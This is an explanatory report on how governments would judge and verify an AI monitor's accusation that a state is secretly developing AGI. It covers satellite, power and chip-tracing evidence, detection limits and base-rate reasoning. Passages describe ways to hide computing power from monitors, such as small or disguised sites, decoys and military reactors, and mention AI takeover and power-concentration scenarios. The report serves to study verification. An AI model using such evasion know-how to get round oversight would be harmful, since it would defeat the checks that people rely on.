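# How governments would weigh and verify an AI monitor's accusation of covert AGI development

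## What is an AI monitor, and what would it accuse a state of?

An AI monitor is an AI system that gathers and analyses data to detect forbidden AI development and reports its findings to people. Some proposals for preventing dangerous AI rely on such a system to watch for secret attempts to build artificial general intelligence. Governments would receive its reports and decide what to do. No AI monitor has yet accused a state of anything, so any account of how officials would respond has to rely on analogies, chiefly from intelligence and arms-control cases such as the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, and from experiments on how people treat machine advice.

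Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all of it. People often discuss the two as one issue because an AI that can do the work of AI researchers could help build a more capable successor.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, name three dangers of building superintelligence too early: human extinction caused by a system whose aims differ from its makers', instability between states, and misuse. They propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt dangerous advances until development can continue without those risks. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, adds a political danger in *AI 2040* (2026). It argues that even if companies keep control of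 their systems, one person or a few people could command the world's only superintelligent AI for some months. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shares the technical worry. It told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November 2026 that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

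*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a contributor to *AI 2040*, supports limits on AI development but concedes that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. It argues that slow, supervised progress could still bring enormous gains.

A secret project threatens any such bargain, because a state that stops while its rival continues still faces the danger and may also lose the race. Astral Codex Ten describes the fear that a government will hide some of its chips, train a military AI on them, and reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, before anyone else can react. Deterrence needs detection as much as treaties do, because a government cannot retaliate against a project it has not found. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025) argues for threatening retaliation against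 any rival's superintelligence project, and also calls for closer surveillance of adversaries' AI programmes.

### Where the idea comes from

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked in a 2012 article whether humanity should build a "global AI Nanny" to delay superintelligence until people understood it better. He thought building one would be less speculative than designing an AI that stays friendly to humans as it rewrites itself.

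The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to global monitoring through a more general problem, the risk that some invention will destroy civilisation. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have only a limited ability to stop individuals from doing terrible things or to solve problems among themselves, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will always be willing to do the damage.

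Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what each wearer is doing, and when it detects something suspicious it passes the feed to a human officer, who can question the wearer, send an inspector or call the police. He estimates that the scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He adds that if a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which suggests that frightened people might tolerate many false alarms. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, and he told the student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

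Alexey Turchin, a writer on global catastrophic risks, applied the idea to AI research. He objects in *Narrow AI Nanny* that Goertzel's nanny would itself be superintelligent, and so would raise the control problem it was meant to postpone. He substitutes "narrow" AI, which is strong in limited fields and draws its power from data, and calls the resulting system "AI Police". It would identify researchers and companies doing illegal AI work, using tools installed in every research centre capable of such work. Turchin writes that it would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots, though he worries that such a centralised system might have one at its own centre. In his scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower gains a decisive advantage through narrow AI, takes over the world and then bans or slows advanced AI research. He says that this plan is "not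 what we recommend" and would prefer a United Nations committee on global risks, though he thinks even that committee would need AI Police.

A monitor that only reports gives its findings to people, who may test, act on or ignore them. A monitor that acts can block the suspected work itself, for instance by disabling a data centre, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone reviews them.

The AI monitor in this report combines parts of both schemes. Like Turchin's police, it looks for forbidden AI development. As in Bostrom's Panopticon, software flags cases and a human decides. But Bostrom's officer has authority over the person wearing the tag, and nobody has that authority over a state with an army. Bostrom finds it unclear how domestic surveillance would help when the danger comes from the incentives of states. He says it might make arms treaties easier to verify, but it could equally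 well make conflict between states worse.

### From sensor data to a decision

Suppose that two states, A and B, have agreed to declare every large data centre, and that they share an AI monitor.

The monitor starts with data: satellite images show new power lines running to a warehouse in state B, and sales records list 20,000 AI chips that no declared site has received. Some of the data may come from national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception), which don't require B's cooperation. Some may come from instruments that B has agreed to host. Either way, the governments need data authentication, which is proof that a record came from the stated sensor and that nobody has altered it.

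The monitor then calculates that the warehouse probably holds the missing chips. This is an inference, because no one has seen a chip there, and it depends on how often a building with such power lines turns out to be a cold store or a battery plant. When the monitor's report reaches the governments, the probability becomes an accusation that B has broken the agreement.

Each government now makes its own assessment, using different information. B's leaders can find out what is in the warehouse. A's analysts can compare the report with their own intelligence, which they may refuse to share in order to protect their sources and methods. A third state, C, may have only the report and its opinion of the people who built the monitor.

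Independent checks come after that, if B allows them. A could demand a challenge inspection (an on-site visit at short notice) or ask a body that neither side controls to examine the records. The last step is the response, which might be a private question to B's ambassador, sanctions, or sabotage. In a crisis, a government might well respond before the checks are complete. If several governments reach the same conclusion from the same sales records, they have not confirmed it independently.

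What counts as good enough evidence depends on the kind of judgement a government is making. An intelligence judgement is an estimate of what is probably true, based on incomplete and often secret material and meant for the government's own leaders. It can be useful at 60 per cent confidence, and the accused has no right to reply. Court rules protect the accused, who can see the evidence and challenge it before an impartial judge. Common-law countries convict of a crime only when the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, because they would rather free a guilty person than punish an innocent one. A government that fears a rival's AGI may think that missing a covert project is worse than making a false accusation.

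Treaty verification is narrower than either. It checks whether a party has kept a specific written rule, using methods that both sides accepted beforehand. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a possible agreement of this type between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. A joint secretariat would receive tamper-evident records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access where it found discrepancies. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

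Even then, somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept, and Daley shows that this is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the governments chose these numbers themselves, based on how much uncertainty they would accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. An AI monitor's accusation would at first be close to an intelligence judgement. It could count as treaty verification only if the accused state had earlier agreed to the monitor's data and methods.

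Officials may also trust the monitor too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst accepts the monitor's explanation of the warehouse and stops looking for others. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative, as when a minister prefers the hunch of a trusted adviser who is wrong more often. Identifying either error requires knowing how accurate the machine is. If a monitor has no record of past accusations, its accuracy is unknown, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a sceptical minister was biased or reasonably cautious.

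### Three different accusations

"State B has a covert AGI project" can mean that B has hidden computing capacity, that B is using it for forbidden training, or that B intends to build AGI. Each claim requires different evidence, and proving one does not prove the next.

Hidden capacity is the most tangible accusation because it involves physical objects. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verifying AI agreements describes sending inspectors to count chips in data centres, and estimating a chip's rough location from how long its signals take to reach several distant servers. Chips missing from the records could point to an AGI project, but also to smuggling for profit, another kind of military programme or bad bookkeeping.

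Forbidden training is harder to establish, because most chips that run finished AI models can also train new ones. An owner can admit to having the chips but say they only run finished models for customers. To test such a claim, MIRI suggests logging data centre activity for later audit, re-running a sample of the work on hardware that both sides trust, and using outside instruments to classify the work from its power draw and network traffic. Large training runs stand out because they need very fast connections between chips. But MIRI notes that cheats could spread a run across many small sites, and that indirect measurements are hard to secure against deliberate deception. Logs and re-runs also require access, so only the outside measurements are available at a site whose existence its owner denies.

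None of those measurements shows what the owner intends, so evidence of intent would have to come mostly from orders, budgets, intercepted messages or insiders. Computing power is also only a rough guide to what a trained model can do, and MIRI judges that evaluators are still falling behind AI's growing capabilities. The word "AGI" is itself open to interpretation, so an accused government could admit to a large training run and sincerely deny that the result would qualify.

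A well-drafted agreement can avoid much of this. In Daley's example, an undeclared run above the threshold is a breach whatever its purpose, so the accuser need not prove intent. Intent still matters when governments choose a response. A state that hid chips to escape export controls and one racing for a decisive military advantage may have broken the same rule, but few governments would want to treat them alike. An official who reads "covert AGI project" in a summary may mistake evidence of hidden chips for evidence of such a race.

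### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agreement limits AGI development, so no state could yet be accused of breaking one. In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said that the two presidents would call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 19 November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as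 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The most specific commitment was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding would affect how a government responds to a monitor's alarm, but it does not limit what either country may build.

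On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which his government hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and the public should have confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The independent checks therefore apply to known developers. The outline includes no way to search for a project that a state has hidden, and no procedure for judging an accusation that one exists.

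*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published on 9 July, addresses that missing part. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research transparent and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through customer records and by spotting large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. Inside those sites, AI systems from different companies and countries monitor one another and report anything suspicious to humans.

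The plan assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can, and it allows for a small share of the world's chips, perhaps 1.5 per cent, escaping the search. By the plan's estimate, a covert project with only those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. More hidden chips would shorten that time, so the plan's safety depends on how well the two governments can find covert projects.

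## What evidence could it show governments?

A covert AGI project needs a building, electricity, chips, money and skilled people, and each can leave traces for an AI monitor to collect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden training and undeclared data centres by how much help they need from the suspected state. Satellite images need almost none, while other methods need the state's permission or special rules for AI hardware. A government with a secret site is unlikely to let inspectors in, so an accusation would usually start from overhead images, trade records and human sources.

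### Buildings, heat and power

Satellite images can show whether a building has the equipment that a large data centre needs. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. From the type, number and size of the cooling units, analysts estimate how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch AI reckons that these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. But analysts can misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A few designs also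 have no obvious cooling outside, including Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Images can also contradict an owner's account. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a developer in the United Arab Emirates who announced in April 2025 that a data centre's steel structures were complete. A picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aircraft showed 35. In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The federation considers satellite images better for following construction at a known site than for finding new sites, because many large data halls look too generic to identify without other information.

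Infrared images record heat, so they might show whether a finished building is in use. A commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 can pick out details about 3.5 metres across. That is probably enough detail to show useful signs of activity at a data centre, though the Federation of American Scientists leaves testing this to future research.

Electricity records offer a separate check. Data centres draw a high and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in America, with individual sites of up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, conclude that a utility would notice a steady 10-megawatt load but could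 not tell from the load alone that it came from AI chips. A hostile state could also forbid the utility from handing over its records. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even if it is underground, but they have to be close by, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

The most common innocent explanation for a large, hot building that uses a lot of electricity is that it is an ordinary data centre or factory. Images, heat and electricity use support an accusation of hidden computing capacity, but not of forbidden training.

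### Chips and money

Chips are in some ways easier to track than buildings, because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An auditor with access to these companies' records could compare the chips that leave the factories with the chips in declared data centres. MIRI's proposed agreement relies mainly on this method, partly because MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could reliably detect secret data centres. China also makes some AI chips, and would have to open its manufacturers' records too.

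A gap between two records can suggest smuggling without proving it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, cites reporting that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage or in transit, or the two counts might have used different methods. The low end of Epoch AI's range for diverted Megaspeed chips is zero. Customs records have similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, but customs services also disagree about the value, type and origin of legal goods.

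Some documents link particular chips to particular buyers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the traffic, since it counted only chips named in the available records.

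Estimates of the whole trade are far larger, but they depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 in cases from indictments and news investigations. It then assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling has been detected, with a median of 25 per cent influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Separately, it multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one handles. Combining the two methods, it estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

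The market data behind such estimates are thin. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

Payments and orders can point to a hidden customer. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through another company. The indictment says that company lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying. But the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of servers reached China, and their arrival does not show what the buyers did with them.

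Most smuggled chips probably have nothing to do with a covert AGI project. Epoch AI's cases include a student who handled six chips and a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and many buyers may just want to run a business. Chip records and financial trails therefore support an accusation of hidden capacity, and they are most persuasive when they trace a large number of chips to one owner or place.

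### Messages, researchers and insiders

Outsiders have a harder time learning what the chips are doing and why. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without information about customers. Even when nobody is hiding a data centre, Epoch AI sometimes knows its location and size but not which company uses it, because rental deals are often secret.

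Intercepted messages can supply names, dates and purposes. Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that private messages had exposed smuggling routes to China and Russia. An authentic order to train a model above the agreed limit and keep it secret would support the accusations of capacity, use and intent together. Few messages would be so clear, because salespeople boast, engineers exaggerate, and officials who mention "the AGI programme" may mean a legal research budget. A government may also withhold its best evidence of intent because releasing it could expose its sources and methods.

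Insiders can describe work that no outside sensor could record. In 2026 somebody leaked a transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, discussed its computing infrastructure and the training of its models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* checked several of the technical claims against company disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. An AI monitor would need to check a whistleblower's account the same way. An honest witness may know only one part of a project or misunderstand a legal one, and some witnesses will have a grudge against their employer.

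Whistleblowers are among the few sources that could support accusations of both forbidden training and intent, but they need a reason to take the risk. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, found that AI workers had no dedicated legal protection and had to rely on patchy state laws in the United States. An employee of a secret government project could face much worse than dismissal. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards. He models the rewards on a US financial regulator's programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

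Hiring and publication patterns give weaker hints. A forum proposal, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, would link job advertisements with building permits, electricity and water use, and satellite data, so that a monitor could notice several small changes around one company or town. Scher suggests following published AI research as the International Atomic Energy Agency follows scientific papers on nuclear work. If twenty specialists in large training runs stop publishing and move to the same city, they could equally have joined a secret project or a company that protects its trade secrets. Such patterns can help a monitor decide where to look for forbidden use, but they give almost no indication of how many chips a project has.

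### Why smaller projects are harder to find

MIRI argues that a large covert project would be hard to hide, because its organisers would have to evade supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers at once. The supply chain is narrow, and relatively few people know how to advance the most capable models. MIRI expects some cheating to escape notice, but is optimistic that this undetected cheating would be too small for a serious attempt at superintelligence.

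The strength of that argument depends on how much computing power the project needs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents use. Below that size, the equipment outside starts to look ordinary.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Cooling equipment outside | Where else such equipment appears |
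|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a large country, and a government would also need to know how many ordinary buildings the classifier wrongly flags.

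The smaller the data centre being sought, the more candidates there are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. In the United States alone, millions of businesses are in the class of electricity customers where a 0.1-megawatt load would go unnoticed.

Technical progress moves projects towards the bottom of the table. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Newer chips fit more computing power into a building, and better methods of training across distant sites reduce the need for a single large site.

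The evidence a monitor could show also depends on where an agreement sets its compute limit. MIRI's draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while two other proposals set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10<sup>27</sup>. Epoch AI rates an H100 at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If a project achieved 40 per cent of that speed, 100 H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's limit in about five months, on a site the size of a shipping container. Passing the higher limit in the same time would take 100,000 of them. The lower limit prohibits much smaller steps towards AGI, but breaches of it would be far harder for a monitor to detect.

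Research leaves even fewer traces, an objection to MIRI's optimism raised by Scher, a member of its own staff. He cites a study of the innovations used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an amount he calls effectively undetectable. A secret team could therefore look for better algorithms with very little equipment. But many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, so the team could not be sure its algorithms worked without testing them at scale, which would make it easier to find.

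Tracking researchers may not remain a reliable way to detect a project either. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for a monitor to follow. But AI systems could take over most of their work, and copies of an AI are much harder to find than people. MIRI's argument is convincing for a project that must soon assemble a very large stock of chips, but much less convincing for one that can spend years on small experiments first.

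### How much computing power could a state hide?

Public tracing gives a rough idea of how many chips are unaccounted for. In figures used by Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. These "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents, since 1 million H100-equivalents is about 5 per cent of the world total in Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Of the 4.5 million without a traced owner, about 1.1 million were in China's share, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

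The share of the world's AI computing capacity with a known location has since grown. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the total, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States, and analysts found many of them through company announcements and news reports, so the increase is weak evidence that anyone could find a site whose owner wanted to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

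A supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could deliberately divert without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80 per cent range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, assuming that China starts a year before the agreement and both governments act competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so that range would be about 200,000 to 2.8 million. The AI Futures Project says that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

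The word "unambiguous" is important because American analysts might notice missing shipments, an unexplained building and a few suspicious messages, and still be unable to prove anything. An AI monitor would probably make its most difficult accusations in that situation.

A MIRI researcher's guess is lower: between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape his organisation's proposed system. He expects the number to fall as hidden chips wear out and monitoring continues. No one has tested his guess or Plan A's estimate in practice. Both also concern a state's total hidden stock, and a monitor might well find 500,000 H100-equivalents on one site but miss the same number scattered in small groups.

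### A file on one suspected site

Suppose the monitor reports an undeclared site in state B with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a file on a data centre in Inner Mongolia that Huawei operates openly, shows how detailed the physical evidence could be. It estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts for computing and cost $6.4 billion. The analysts dated the first land clearing to October 2023. They used coloured blurs on moving cooling fans and, at one building, cars parked outside to judge that buildings were operating. They left one of the three zones out of the total because it lacked the cooling that AI work requires. A local government notice helped them predict when the next building would open.

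Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure for Nvidia's H100. The site in state B might therefore need 100 to 210 megawatts, depending on its chips. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses in its cost estimates, the site would cost about $4 billion to $8 billion and would have required payments to suppliers.

A complete file would contain:

- dated images from before construction to the present, with a count of the cooling units and a range for the site's power use;
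- infrared images or electricity records that show when the machines started running;
- sales, customs and shipping records that connect enough chips to the site (about 45,000 physical chips might be enough, if most were newer and faster than the H100);
- payments that connect the chips, the building and its power supply to the same owner;
- messages or testimony from people who know what the machines are running and who ordered the work;
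- the origin of every item, with proof that nobody has altered it and a note of any items that derive from the same original record;
- the other explanations that analysts considered, the evidence against each one, and the searches that found nothing.

Evidence that tests other explanations for the site is easy to neglect. A cryptocurrency mine would use different chips, and a smelter would need regular deliveries of ore. If the monitor has looked for such deliveries and found none, the file should include that result. It should also include anything that counts against the accusation, such as a building that seems too small for its supposed contents.

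If the monitor had no access to the site, the file would probably lack any record of the computations, so B could still say that the chips only run finished models. An engineer who defected could confirm that a large training run had taken place without knowing what B's leaders meant to do with the model. The file might also not show how long the training had been going on, which a government would badly want to know before deciding how quickly to respond.

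The monitor would do better to report its confidence in each part of an accusation separately. It might be 95 per cent confident that the site holds a large number of undeclared chips, 60 per cent confident that the chips are being used to train a forbidden model, and unable to give any useful figure for intent.

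## How much should an alarm change a government's estimate?

How far an alarm should move a government depends on the monitor's accuracy and on how likely the accusation was beforehand. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two. Its odds form is:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the alarm if the accusation is true, divided by its probability if the accusation is false. For a yes-or-no alarm, this is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate.

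This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 2 per cent of states in B's position have a covert AGI project. The monitor raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the states that have one and for 5 per cent of those that do not. The odds before the alarm are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18. The odds after the alarm are therefore 18 to 49, a probability of about 27 per cent.

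Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such states, 20 have a project, and the monitor flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 innocent states, so only 18 of the 67 alarms are true. The alarm makes a project about 13 times more likely, but B is still probably innocent.

The base rate of 2 per cent matters as much as the monitor's accuracy, and nobody knows what it should be. Governments that accept the same report in good faith can end up far apart because they started apart:

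| Probability before | After an alarm | After an alarm and an independent source with a likelihood ratio of 9 | If the monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 8 per cent | 45 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 27 per cent | 77 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 67 per cent | 95 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

### When a second source adds nothing

The 77 per cent in the table could come from an engineer who defects from B and describes a secret training run. If such testimony is nine times more likely when the project exists than when it does not, the odds that it exists rise from 18:49 to 162:49.

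That multiplication is valid only if the engineer's account is independent of the alarm. Suppose instead that an allied intelligence service also accuses B, but its analysts worked from the same satellite images and sales records. Once the monitor had raised its alarm, their report would look much the same whether or not B was guilty. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the probability stays at about 27 per cent. Governments made the mistake of counting the same evidence more than once over Iraq, where many reports relied on one bad source.

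Different sensors can also be wrong for the same reason. An infrared image, an electricity record and a photograph of the roof could all point to a data centre when the building is a cryptocurrency mine. If the monitor has already mistaken the mine for an AGI project because of its cooling units, the electricity record might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would raise the government's estimate from 27 per cent to about 36 per cent. Evidence that a mine would not produce, such as a sales record for AI chips, would raise the estimate far more.

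### One site among 100,000 buildings

The base rate is much lower when a monitor searches a whole country. Suppose it scans 100,000 buildings, one of which is a hidden data centre, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It will produce about 100 false alarms. Even if it is certain to flag the real site, any one flagged building has only about a 1 per cent chance of being the data centre.

A further check can shrink the list quickly if it is independent of the first. If closer photographs cleared 99 per cent of the innocent buildings and kept 90 per cent of real sites, the list would shrink to about one innocent building and probably the real one, few enough for inspectors to visit in a week.

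A classifier's alarms can be much less reliable in use than in testing if the thing it looks for is rarer in use. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an ocean-monitoring service that uses an AI classifier to search satellite radar images for internal solitary waves, large waves that travel beneath the sea's surface. The classifier's developers trained and tested it on equal numbers of images with and without waves. In that test, 79 per cent of the images it flagged contained a wave. In use, only about one image in twenty contained a wave, and the share among flagged images fell to 19 per cent. Experts had to reject 26,472 false alarms.

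Requiring a higher score before flagging an image cut false alarms by 77 per cent, but it also reduced the share of waves the classifier found from 96 per cent to 82 per cent. Pinelo and colleagues later built a better model and tested it at the realistic rate of one in twenty. Even this careful test was too optimistic. They predicted that 93 per cent of the model's alarms would be true, but in operation 79 per cent were, and the model found only two-thirds of the waves.

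An AI monitor might also report a probability of guilt, and a government would make a related mistake if it took that figure at face value. Suppose the monitor's developers trained it on equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases, and it reports 95 per cent. That figure is based on half of all suspects being guilty, so it amounts to a likelihood ratio of 19. If the base rate is actually 2 per cent, the probability of guilt is about 28 per cent. A government therefore has to know which base rate the monitor's figure includes before using it.

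### Rates that nobody has measured

The wave experts could learn the real base rate by looking at the flagged images, but governments have no confirmed covert AGI project to learn from. They therefore can't measure the base rate or how often the monitor detects real projects.

Astronomers who search for alien signals have the same difficulty. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) reports how one AI detector performed on test signals, since no real ones are available. Of 1,200 test signals of the kind it had trained on, the detector found 663, or 55 per cent. Its threshold was meant to give a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. On 300 clean images of telescope noise, it raised 4 false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of 0.5 to 3.4 per cent. In the search of 100,000 buildings, that range would mean 500 to 3,400 false alarms.

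The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the detection rate, because innocent buildings are plentiful. Even so, a tester would need to run the monitor on about 3,000 of them without a false alarm to be 95 per cent sure that the rate was below 0.1 per cent. Testers can use declared data centres to measure the detection rate, but the owners of those centres were not trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimates of what satellites and power records can detect also assume no deliberate concealment.

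Even simple concealment lowers the detection rate. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only with great difficulty, mainly because AI hardware needs so much hands-on repair. Disguising the data centre as an ordinary industrial building is easier, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and workers can come and go without attracting attention. A state might also avoid leaving electricity records by using a military nuclear reactor, since some produce enough power for 100,000 H100s, as Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

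Deception can also raise the false alarm rate. B might make empty warehouses look busy to exhaust the inspectors and discredit the monitor, or a rival might plant records to get B accused. Suppose that in the example concealment cuts the detection rate from 90 to 30 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 6, and an alarm raises the probability to only 11 per cent. Decoys that triple the false alarm rate would have the same effect on their own. With both concealment and decoys, the ratio is 2 and an alarm raises the probability from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. A government that relies on the rates from peaceful testing would still put it at 27 per cent.

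Catching B disguising a building is itself evidence of a covert AGI project, since most innocent owners have no reason to disguise their buildings. But B might also disguise a weapons plant or a warehouse of smuggled chips.

### What silence proves

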